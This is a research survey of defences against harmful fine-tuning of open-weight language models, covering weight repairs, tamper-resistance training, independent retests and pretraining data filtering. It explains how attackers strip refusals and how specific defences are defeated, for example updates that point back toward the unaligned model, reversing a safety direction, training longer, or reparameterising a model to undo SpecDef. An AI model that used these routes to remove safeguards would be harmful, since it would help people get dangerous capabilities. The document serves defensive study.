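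On Foundry, the host would have to repeat the repair each time a customer tuned the model again. The host also has to apply its pass thresholds to the repaired weights. A managed service like Tinker could repair a model before export, but the customer could then change the weights. A company should retest a repaired model even after an innocent change, such as compressing it to save memory.

The most obvious repair is more safety training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several training methods and found that DPO generally restored the most safety but made the model somewhat less useful. Safe LoRA, Antidote and the Safety Direction Adapter edit the weights directly instead, which takes minutes at most.

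### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two models that developers of open weights often publish together: a base model and its aligned chat version. For each layer, they subtract one from the other:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V records how alignment training moved that layer. The customer's fine-tuning produced a LoRA update ΔW for the same layer, and Safe LoRA projects it onto the space that V spans:

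C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the host replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it leaves the layer unchanged. Hsu and colleagues use an approximation of C that is about 250 times faster to compute and also rescales the update.

Suppose a layer has only two weights and alignment moved it in the direction (0, 1). An update of (4, 1) projects to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is about 0.24. If the threshold τ is 0.35, the host replaces the update with (0, 1). An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.8, so the host leaves it unchanged.

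Projection during training removes the part of a step that lies in a protected direction. Safe LoRA instead keeps only the part of an update that lies along the alignment direction, which assumes that movement along that direction is safe. But projection ignores the sign, so an update of (0, −1), which points straight back towards the unaligned model, has a similarity of 1 with its projection and passes unchanged. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

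The results on Llama-2-7B-Chat were very good. An attack counted as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and the original model's attack success rate was 3.0%.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 out of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
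| Alpaca | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 out of 10 |

The second row is the most informative because the customer had taught the model a useful skill. The original model scored 34% on the summaries, so the repair preserved nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning. In the first row, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the repaired model was almost exactly as useful as the original (6.31). The repair may have undone most of the fine-tuning, which is fine when all the data was harmful.

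*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that Safe LoRA did excellently on Llama-2-7B, but *SafeGene* (2026) reports a less favourable result on Qwen2.5-7B, where Safe LoRA left an average attack success rate of 40.6% on two benchmarks. The three other methods in that comparison left between 33.8% and 37.8%, so none of the four did well. *SafeGene* ran its competitors with default settings, which may have hurt Safe LoRA. *SafeMERGE* (2025), by contrast, tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.0 when it re-ran Safe LoRA on four families of models.

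Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and measured the share of safe responses after applying Safe LoRA. The share was only 4% to 53% when the training data was purely harmful, which is also the kind of upload a data screen is most likely to catch. It was 68% to 99% when the harmful data was mixed with an ordinary task.

The paper's own method, TRACE, reached at least 94% in every case. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on harmful and ordinary data, and after each step it trains a small patch to restore the refusals. The host then adds the same patch to every customer's model.

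### Antidote: removing parameters

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, try to find the weights that matter most for harmful answers and set them to zero. They run harmful requests with harmful answers through the tuned model and score each weight w_j:

h_j = average over the examples of |w_j| × ‖X_j‖

X_j is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.2. The host removes the highest-scoring weights, by default the top 20%.

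Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify film reviews, using data that included 20% harmful examples, and then repaired the model by removing some of its weights. A moderation model flagged 79.4% of responses to harmful requests before the repair and 64.6% after it, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Removing 25% of the weights lowered the harmful share further, to 57.0%, but reduced accuracy to 80.1%. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, the repair did not lower the harmful share (52.3% before, 52.9% after).

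Antidote's main advantage was its stability across learning rates. On maths data at the highest learning rate tested, 79.8% of responses were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 77.3% with Lisa and 68.8% with Antidote. Lisa worked much better at low learning rates, but the model then learned little maths.

The evidence that Antidote finds specifically harmful weights is weak. When Huang and colleagues chose which weights to remove using benign data instead of harmful data, the share of harmful outputs was only 1.1 percentage points higher on average. In another test, the share was 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples and 72.1% when they used no data and removed the largest weights. Much of the effect may come from removing large weights, whether or not they are specifically harmful.

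*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports a better result for Antidote, an attack success rate of 10.8% on a model tuned to write database queries. The paper's own method, which further trains the model on a single safety example, reduced the rate to zero. But when Li and colleagues tested that method on models fine-tuned only on harmful examples, the share of safe responses ranged from 2% to 100%. Repair methods, like training-stage defences, tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them.

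### The deployer of someone else's checkpoint

A host knows what training it ran, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face may not know what data was used or whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) bases its threat model on this company, the deployer. The deployer did not control the training and often lacks the resources to align the model again, but it decides whether to release the model and controls how it is served. It also has the developer's original aligned model for comparison.

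The attacker is an ordinary user with black-box access, who can send requests and read the answers but can't see or change the weights. Han and Takahashi test fixed harmful requests and leave out prompts that an attacker has optimised against the patched model. They also don't assume that the checkpoint (here, a published set of weights) contains a hidden trigger.

Unlike the hospital that tunes its own model, the deployer can't use a training-stage defence. It can only repair the model, put filters around it or reject it.

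### How the Safety Direction Adapter works

Han and Takahashi run harmful and harmless prompts through the original aligned model and record its activations at the end of each prompt, before it answers. In each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

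ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The strength λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Because v and W both come from the aligned model, the same patch can be used on every model fine-tuned from it.

Suppose that, for a harmful request, the aligned model's matrix would produce an output of 3 along v, but the fine-tuned model's matrix produces only 1. With λ = 0.2, the patch adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which raises the output along v to 1.6 without changing it in any other direction. The increase makes refusal more likely, but the patch also increases the output for harmless requests with a positive output along v, which may cause false refusals.

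Finding the direction for the small models takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The deployer stores the patch as a small adapter and can load or remove it without retraining.

### What the patch restored

Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 public derivatives of four small base models, filtered them by their documentation and picked a varied set by hand. The main study covers eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. These twelve include models for calling software functions, writing code and assessing cyber threats, as well as one whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The researchers also tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

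The table gives average scores out of 100 on 15 public benchmarks for the original aligned model, the fine-tuned models and the patched models. Higher scores are always better. "Cyber" measures whether a model avoids helping with hacking, and the next column measures whether it accepts harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Base model | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
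|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 → 50.9 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 56.1 → 59.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 → 27.9 | 16.9 → 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 → 68.2 | 62.3 → 60.1 → 69.0 | 46.4 → 26.3 → 24.4 | 31.2 → 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 → 66.0 → 67.2 | 74.9 → 66.6 → 70.5 | 35.1 → 31.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 → 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.6 → 69.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 43.0 → 40.5 |

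The loss of safety was smaller and less regular than in the 2023 experiments. The eight small Llama models lost 4.9 points on average, or 3.1 without the one that was the base model from before instruction training, which isn't really a fine-tune. A model trained on content-safety data lost 14.2 points, while the one whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost only 1.9. That 1.9 seems too small, and the researchers may have hidden some of the damage by giving every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Still, a deployer can't judge a checkpoint's safety from its description.

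The patch raised average safety in all four groups, and in each group the patched models scored higher than the original aligned model. False refusals also increased in every group, most of all in the 27-billion-parameter models, where acceptance of harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5.

The general-ability results are weak evidence about the small Llama models, which had hardly any measured ability left to lose. Half of the score comes from MMLU, a test with four options per question, so random guessing on MMLU alone would contribute about 12.5 points, more than these models' total of 7.3. Han and Takahashi accept this limitation. They also didn't test each model on its own task, so a deployer would still have to check that, for example, a patched function-calling model calls functions correctly.

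The patch also failed on some models, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight small Llama models scored lower overall after the patch. One Qwen coding model had lost 13.8 points overall, and the patch recovered only 0.1.

On the same Llama models, an earlier method called RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the new patch. RESTA adds the difference between the aligned model and a deliberately unaligned copy. The method also slightly reduced false refusals, and the two methods tied on the overall average. A deployer whose users often ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects might reasonably prefer RESTA.

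The biggest doubt concerns the judges, three language models that all agreed on only 22.4% of responses. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict, which gives a safety gain of 8.5 points for the small Llama models. One judge alone gives a gain of 12.1 points and each of the other two gives −0.1, although these single-judge figures leave out two of the models. The researchers describe the size of the gains as directional evidence only.

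### Why publishing the patched weights gives no assurance

Users can't remove the patch while the deployer serves the model, because every request goes through the patched weights. They can still look for prompts that get around it.

If the deployer publishes the patched model, it is no longer the last party able to change it. An attacker may not even need to fine-tune the model again, because the unpatched checkpoint is still available where the deployer found it. The patched copy may still help honest users who would otherwise have downloaded the unpatched one.

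Publishing the adapter is itself risky because someone could reverse the safety direction to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review their adapters for misuse and release them in stages.

### Does repair restore refusals only on the test prompts?

A repair may teach a model to refuse only requests like those in the benchmark. Han and Takahashi's results are open to this objection because they used about 60% of each benchmark to find the safety direction and the rest to test it. The two parts share no prompts, but they have the same style and subjects. Antidote has a similar problem, since its repair data and test requests come from the same collection. Safe LoRA is less open to the objection because it uses no prompts, although a host could still choose τ to suit a particular test.

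A better test would be to find the direction with four of the five safety benchmarks, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each benchmark has been left out once. Li and colleagues do something similar by training their patch on one collection of harmful requests and testing it on another. Their strong results suggest that a repair can generalise to new requests, at least to direct ones in a familiar form.

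These tests don't show how a repaired model responds to someone trying to get around the repair. To find out, testers would have to search for prompts that defeat the repaired model, including long conversations and prompts in other languages. They should also repair models with known hidden triggers and check whether the triggers still work, because a deployer can't assume that a checkpoint from an unknown source has no hidden triggers.

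Each of these tests should also include harmless requests. One version of Han and Takahashi's patch raised the cyber score of the small Qwen models by 26.8 points, far more than the main version did. But acceptance of harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6, so much of the apparent gain probably came from refusing almost everything.

Testers should also read whole answers. In some of Han and Takahashi's examples, the majority verdict changed from compliance to refusal though the answer's opening had hardly changed. Human reviewers could check a sample of these cases before the deployer relies on the score.

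## Training weights to resist later fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore both training-stage defences and repairs. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs an alignment-stage defence, which prepares the model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails.

In the notation θ' = A(θ₀, D), the developer would ideally choose a θ₀ for which

harm(A(θ₀, D)) stays low for every A and D within the attack budget

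Nobody can check every fine-tuning procedure and dataset an attacker might use, so each method trains against a simplified version of the attacker. The developer also has to keep the model useful, and usually trainable on harmless data, because many people download open weights to fine-tune them.

### TAR: simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attack the model repeatedly while they train it. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The loss is

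L(θ) = λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ, and applying the gradient computed at the attacked weights to the original weights. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 3 to 1, where L_TR has a slope of −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the developer changes the original weight from 3 to 3.05.

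The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Earlier work maximised the attacker's own training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which makes it as uncertain as possible about the next token. This eventually impeded the attacker throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they use the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

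In this threat model, the attacker has the weights and can use any fine-tuning method, but is limited to about 500 steps of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 attacks that varied the data, optimiser, learning rate and other settings. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25% and lower scores are safer. The last column shows how TAR changed accuracy on other subjects before any attack.

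| Subject | No defence | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR protected refusals much less well. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful test prompts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model (the paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. These figures are more relevant than the knowledge results for a developer who mainly wants refusals to survive.

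Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early on and added others after those attacks broke an intermediate version of TAR. This helped them find weaknesses, but it also means they developed TAR against some of the attacks in the final test. TAR's robustness still varied under LoRA-style training and some unfamiliar learning rates.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let the attacker's training proceed but try to make it ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. An attacker's step of size η changes the benign loss by approximately

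change in benign loss ≈ −η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients have a negative dot product, a harmful fine-tuning step raises the benign loss. For example, with gradients of length 2 and 3, a cosine of −0.5 between them and η = 0.01, one harmful step raises the benign loss by 0.03. An honest user's step lowers the benign loss and raises the harmful one, so ordinary fine-tuning should still work.

In simplified form, the method, SEAM, minimises

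L(θ) = −log L_harm(θ) + L_refusal(θ) + 0.01 cos(g_h, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The second trains refusals, and without it the model lost nearly all its ability before any attack. The third pushes the gradients in opposite directions. Computing its exact gradient would require a matrix of second derivatives with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by moving the weights slightly and measuring the gradients again. The third term still roughly triples the training time.

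In the main tests, an attacker trained Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. The model protected by SEAM had the lowest harmfulness of all the defended models at every learning rate. At the highest rate, its average score on general benchmarks fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some. Before the attack, SEAM had lowered the model's average score by less than one point.

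Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%. They say no attack in their main series met this test. But in a separate experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and the general score stayed at 49.7%, so the attack narrowly succeeded by their own criterion. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%.

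Collapsing the model also sets an attacker back less than the name "self-destructive" suggests. Wang and colleagues found the collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but an attacker can return to the downloaded copy and try again with gentler settings. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into benign data at shares of up to 20%, the model's general score hardly changed, and harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without the defence. In this test, SEAM therefore worked by resisting the attack rather than by collapsing the model. They largely leave for future research attacks designed to gain harmful skills while preserving general ability.

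### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, a 2024 method from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, targets the model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning can quickly restore harmful answers partly because the model still represents the relevant content internally. RepNoise tries to replace those representations with random noise, so that the attacker's gradient has little to work with. As *A Few Steps Further* describes methods of this kind, the loss is

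L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + α R(θ)

L_align keeps the model safe and useful, the second term makes harmful answers less likely, and R measures how far activations on harmful text are from noise. RepNoise computes R in each layer as a maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. In its standard form, it is

R = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(z, z')] − 2E[k(a, z)]

Here a and a' are activations on harmful text, z and z' are samples of noise, and k is near 1 for similar vectors and near 0 for very different ones. If the harmful activations form a tight cluster far from the noise, the first average is large, the last is small, and R is high. R is zero when the activations and the noise have the same distribution.

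Wang and colleagues suggest why this might not be enough. They plotted gradients from harmful and benign batches and found that RepNoise had scattered the harmful ones without separating them from the benign ones. They argue that over many batches the random parts cancel, leaving a direction that still helps the attacker. This is plausible, but gradient plots alone can't show that attacks succeed because the harmful and benign gradients overlap.

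### One kind of defence, two different attackers

Some alignment-stage defences aim to protect a hosted model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a customer controls only the uploaded data. The provider prepares one model before any customer arrives, by combining two earlier methods, Vaccine and Booster.

Vaccine works on activations. During refusal training, it shifts each attention layer's output h in the direction that makes refusal hardest, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

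h̃ = h + ρ g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to h, and ρ sets the size of the shift. Booster works on the weights. It simulates one harmful step and penalises the progress the step makes:

penalty = L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − ε g_h/‖g_h‖)

If the step would cut the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.6, the penalty is 0.4. If training can find weights where the step cuts the loss only to 1.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The hybrid adds the two methods' gradients together, so each training step takes about four times as much compute as usual.

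Akram and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one pass over 500 harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions. In the table, a lower moderation score means safer content.

| Preparation | Explicit refusals after attack | Moderation score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Hybrid | 20% | 0.315 |
| Hybrid, repeated run | 40% | 0.329 |

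The test had ten questions, so one answer changes the refusal rate by 10 points, and repeating the hybrid run doubled its refusal rate. Akram and colleagues say the gap between 20% and 50% is not statistically significant. They tested no undefended model, so the results don't measure how much any of the methods helped. Their threat model includes a customer who hides some harmful examples among benign ones, but every example in the test was harmful.

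Even a large, careful version of this experiment would not show that the same weights are safe to release. A defence that survives one pass through the data may be useful to a host, which can limit the number of epochs and the learning rate, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep training. TAR's tests are relevant to that attacker because they vary the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps as well as the data.

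If a defense works against an attacker who has the weights, that is better evidence that it will work in a hosted service than the reverse, because the attacker can copy any procedure a host uses. But the tests would still have to cover the kinds of data a customer might upload, including data that is covertly harmful.

### What happened when others retested the defences

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined RepNoise and TAR. According to the summary in *A Few Steps Further*, repeating an attack with different random seeds could overturn the original conclusions, as could changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or fine-tuning data. None of these changes requires much insight into the defence, and an attacker might make one by accident by using a different standard training program.

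Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found the same fragility when they varied the learning rate. They fine-tuned each model on biosecurity material until it answered 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, or for 510 steps if it never did.

| Model | Steps at lowest learning rate | At 5 times that rate | At 10 times | At 30 times |
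|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Both defences would have looked strong in an evaluation that used only the lowest rate. At the other rates, TAR delayed the attacker by dozens of steps and RepNoise by fewer. Part of that delay arose because the defended models started at about 30%, while the undefended model started at 48%. Domenic Rosati is lead author on both this paper and RepNoise, so he had no obvious reason to make RepNoise look weak.

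#### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* tests what happens when an attacker continues the same attack for longer. The study applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. It then fine-tuned each of the 24 defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 points during each run, and 600 questions measured general capability.

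In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The mean increase was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022. The results on Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence than the fact that every run got worse. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

Most of the defended models failed in fewer than three epochs. Harmfulness usually rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so in these cases the defence hardly delayed the attack.

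Some attacks increased both harmfulness and capability. On Llama-2 with Vaccine, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537. Counting repeats, this attack used 54 times as many examples as Akram and colleagues' test of the hybrid, which also used a Llama-2 model of the same size.

The main exception was VAA, a defence that trains the model to refuse even when its weights are changed slightly, and concentrates on the examples the model forgets most easily. On the Zephyr model, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout fine-tuning at every learning rate. But before fine-tuning, the defended model had a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so its developer would have released a much less capable model.

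In other runs, the attacker damaged the model. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Zephyr lost less capability with CTRAP, a defence that is meant to make the model collapse under harmful training. Its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, a trade-off an attacker would probably accept.

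The study's explanation is that each defence protects only a limited region around the released weights. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model to withstand shifts of size ρ, but not the shifts of 10ρ that a long attack may well produce. The same reasoning applies to TAR, SEAM and RepNoise, which were not among the six defences. TAR simulates only 64 steps. SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but both gradients change as the attacker trains.

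Each run used one seed, one dataset and a finite budget, so the study doesn't show whether VAA on Zephyr would withstand a longer attack or one using different data.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that changes other than fine-tuning also defeat some of these safeguards, although TAR mostly held up better than SEAM.

### SpecDef: making every training step unstable

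Rosati and colleagues treat resistance as a question of convergence, meaning how many steps an optimiser needs to reach its target. For the best gradient methods on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that guarantees an error below ε is about

steps ≈ √(2Ld²/ε)

L is the curvature, or how sharply the slope of the loss can change as the weights move, and d is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's target. A developer can raise L but has little control over d, because a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, since large ones overshoot and make the loss explode. By this formula, raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100.

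Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. Every weight matrix W stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values measure the stretching. These values make up the matrix's spectrum. SpecDef writes W as UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, multiplies the largest ones by a factor α to get Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

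(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W

Suppose a layer doubles its input, y = 2x. The developer replaces it with y = c(wx), where w = 2,000,000 and c = 0.000001. The output is the same, but adding 0.000001 to c doubles the output. Adding the same amount to the original weight would have changed the output by one part in two million. An optimiser with an ordinary step size will therefore ruin the model's performance.

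The change took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model, and benchmark scores changed by at most one point. With α = 10,000 in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity fine-tuning failed at every learning rate tested because the model's ability to predict text broke down within a few steps. The same setting was less reliable against fine-tuning on harmful requests. For most learning rates, only some runs broke down, but all runs did when α was 1,000,000.

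A setting that is too weak can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended 20-billion-parameter model took 580 steps to reach the target. The version defended with α = 1,000 took about 16, although at least one of the runs broke down.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A hospital could run the downloaded model but not adapt it to its own notes, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing open weights. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data. They don't claim that SpecDef is secure, since an attacker who recognises the inserted layers can reverse the change.

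### The limit on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues then prove that hiding the change better would not solve the problem. They consider a network of weight matrices with activation functions between them. They assume that the activation functions do not amplify their inputs much, that similar limits apply to the functions' derivatives, and that the training data is bounded. These assumptions are realistic for most language models, though attention layers need further technical conditions.

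Under these assumptions, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit and keep the model's answers the same has to do it through the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can then rewrite the model in an equivalent form that is easier to train. If M is the largest singular value in any layer, a model about k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

Suppose training works normally once the largest singular value is 10 or less. For M = 1,000,000, the attacker needs k = 6, because 1,000,000^(1/6) = 10. If the developer squares M to a trillion, which makes the defence a million times stronger by the developer's own measure, the attacker needs k = 12 and a model only twice as large as before.

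The experiments fit this pattern. When all layers of a small model were protected, undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times larger for α = 100,000, 6 times larger for 1,000,000 and 10 times larger for 10,000,000. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rosati and colleagues had only enough computing power to test the attack on one protected layer.

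They conclude that any method that works by lengthening the attacker's training has this weakness. This applies most clearly to SpecDef, which changes only the curvature and leaves the model's behaviour alone. It is less clear that the theorem covers everything TAR and SEAM do, because both also change what the model computes, and SEAM tries to make harmful training destructive as well as slow. The theorem doesn't rule out some other approaches, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model before release.

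The proof assumes an attacker who knows about the defence and has the skill to rewrite the model. Someone who runs a standard fine-tuning program and gives up when it fails lacks both that knowledge and that skill.

### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

People use locks and passwords even though neither stops every attacker. Similarly, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning more expensive could stop many of the people who would otherwise try it. Rosati and colleagues agree that this holds for low-skilled and poorly funded attackers, but say that a high training cost would not stop a state that wants help with weapons.

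As a hypothetical example, suppose removing the refusals from an undefended model costs $20, a defence multiplies that cost by 100, and 1,000 people want a model without refusals. If 950 of them are unwilling to spend $2,000, and each person has to remove the refusals alone, the defence stops 95% of them.

With open weights, if any of the other 50 people publishes the modified model, the 950 can download it for free. This is a realistic worry, since Han and Takahashi's sample of public models included one whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. Similarly, an expert who defeats the defence can publish a program that does it automatically, so others don't need the same skill. A higher cost therefore helps most when successful attackers keep their models to themselves, as a criminal group might, or when hosting sites remove such uploads quickly.

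A delay matters if somebody uses the time. With the same invented multiplier, an attack that took an hour would take about four days, which is almost nothing for a model that people will be able to download for years. With a multiplier of 1,000, it would take about six weeks. That could be valuable if the model is good at finding software flaws and companies use the time to fix them. It would matter much less for knowledge about pathogens that will be just as dangerous in ten years.

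The measured multipliers are far smaller than 100. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the fastest attack took 10 steps on the undefended model, 30 on RepNoise and 66 on TAR.

Resistance may be more useful against accidents, where nobody is trying to defeat it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, as an honest team might do to reduce false refusals. Before fine-tuning, both the ordinary model and the SEAM model refused all unsafe requests. Afterwards, the ordinary model refused 90% of them and the SEAM model 98%.

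A defence also makes a model less useful to honest users, whether or not anyone attacks it. The loss was small for SEAM in Wang and colleagues' tests. With SpecDef, users cannot fine-tune the model at all, and the biosecurity version of TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by 12.6 percentage points. That is a lot for every user to lose if the defence adds only a few dozen training steps to an attack.

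## Leaving knowledge or parameters out of a released model

Resistance training such as TAR leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and tries to stop an attacker from extracting it. A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the model from the start, so that removing the refusals reveals less, or withhold the part of the model that an attacker would need to change. If tests before release show that even a maliciously tuned copy would add little to what attackers can already do, the developer may decide that neither measure is needed.

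### Filtering the pretraining data

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If the developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that no longer refuses but lacks the knowledge to answer. The attacker then has to teach it the subject, which should take far more data than the ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

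O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, so the program keeps them.
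2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and separates dangerous material from ordinary biology. The developer discards any document that scores above a threshold.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage of more specialised text, and those documents must have included a lot of harmless biology. Even so, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

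### How much later training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them for two passes over the same 24,453 documents, a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models learned nothing more about the dangerous subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. A well-meaning team that fine-tunes a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

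The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so running 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect the training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to write it. However, nobody knows how good the data has to be, and if someone published a suitable dataset, later attackers wouldn't have to pay for one.

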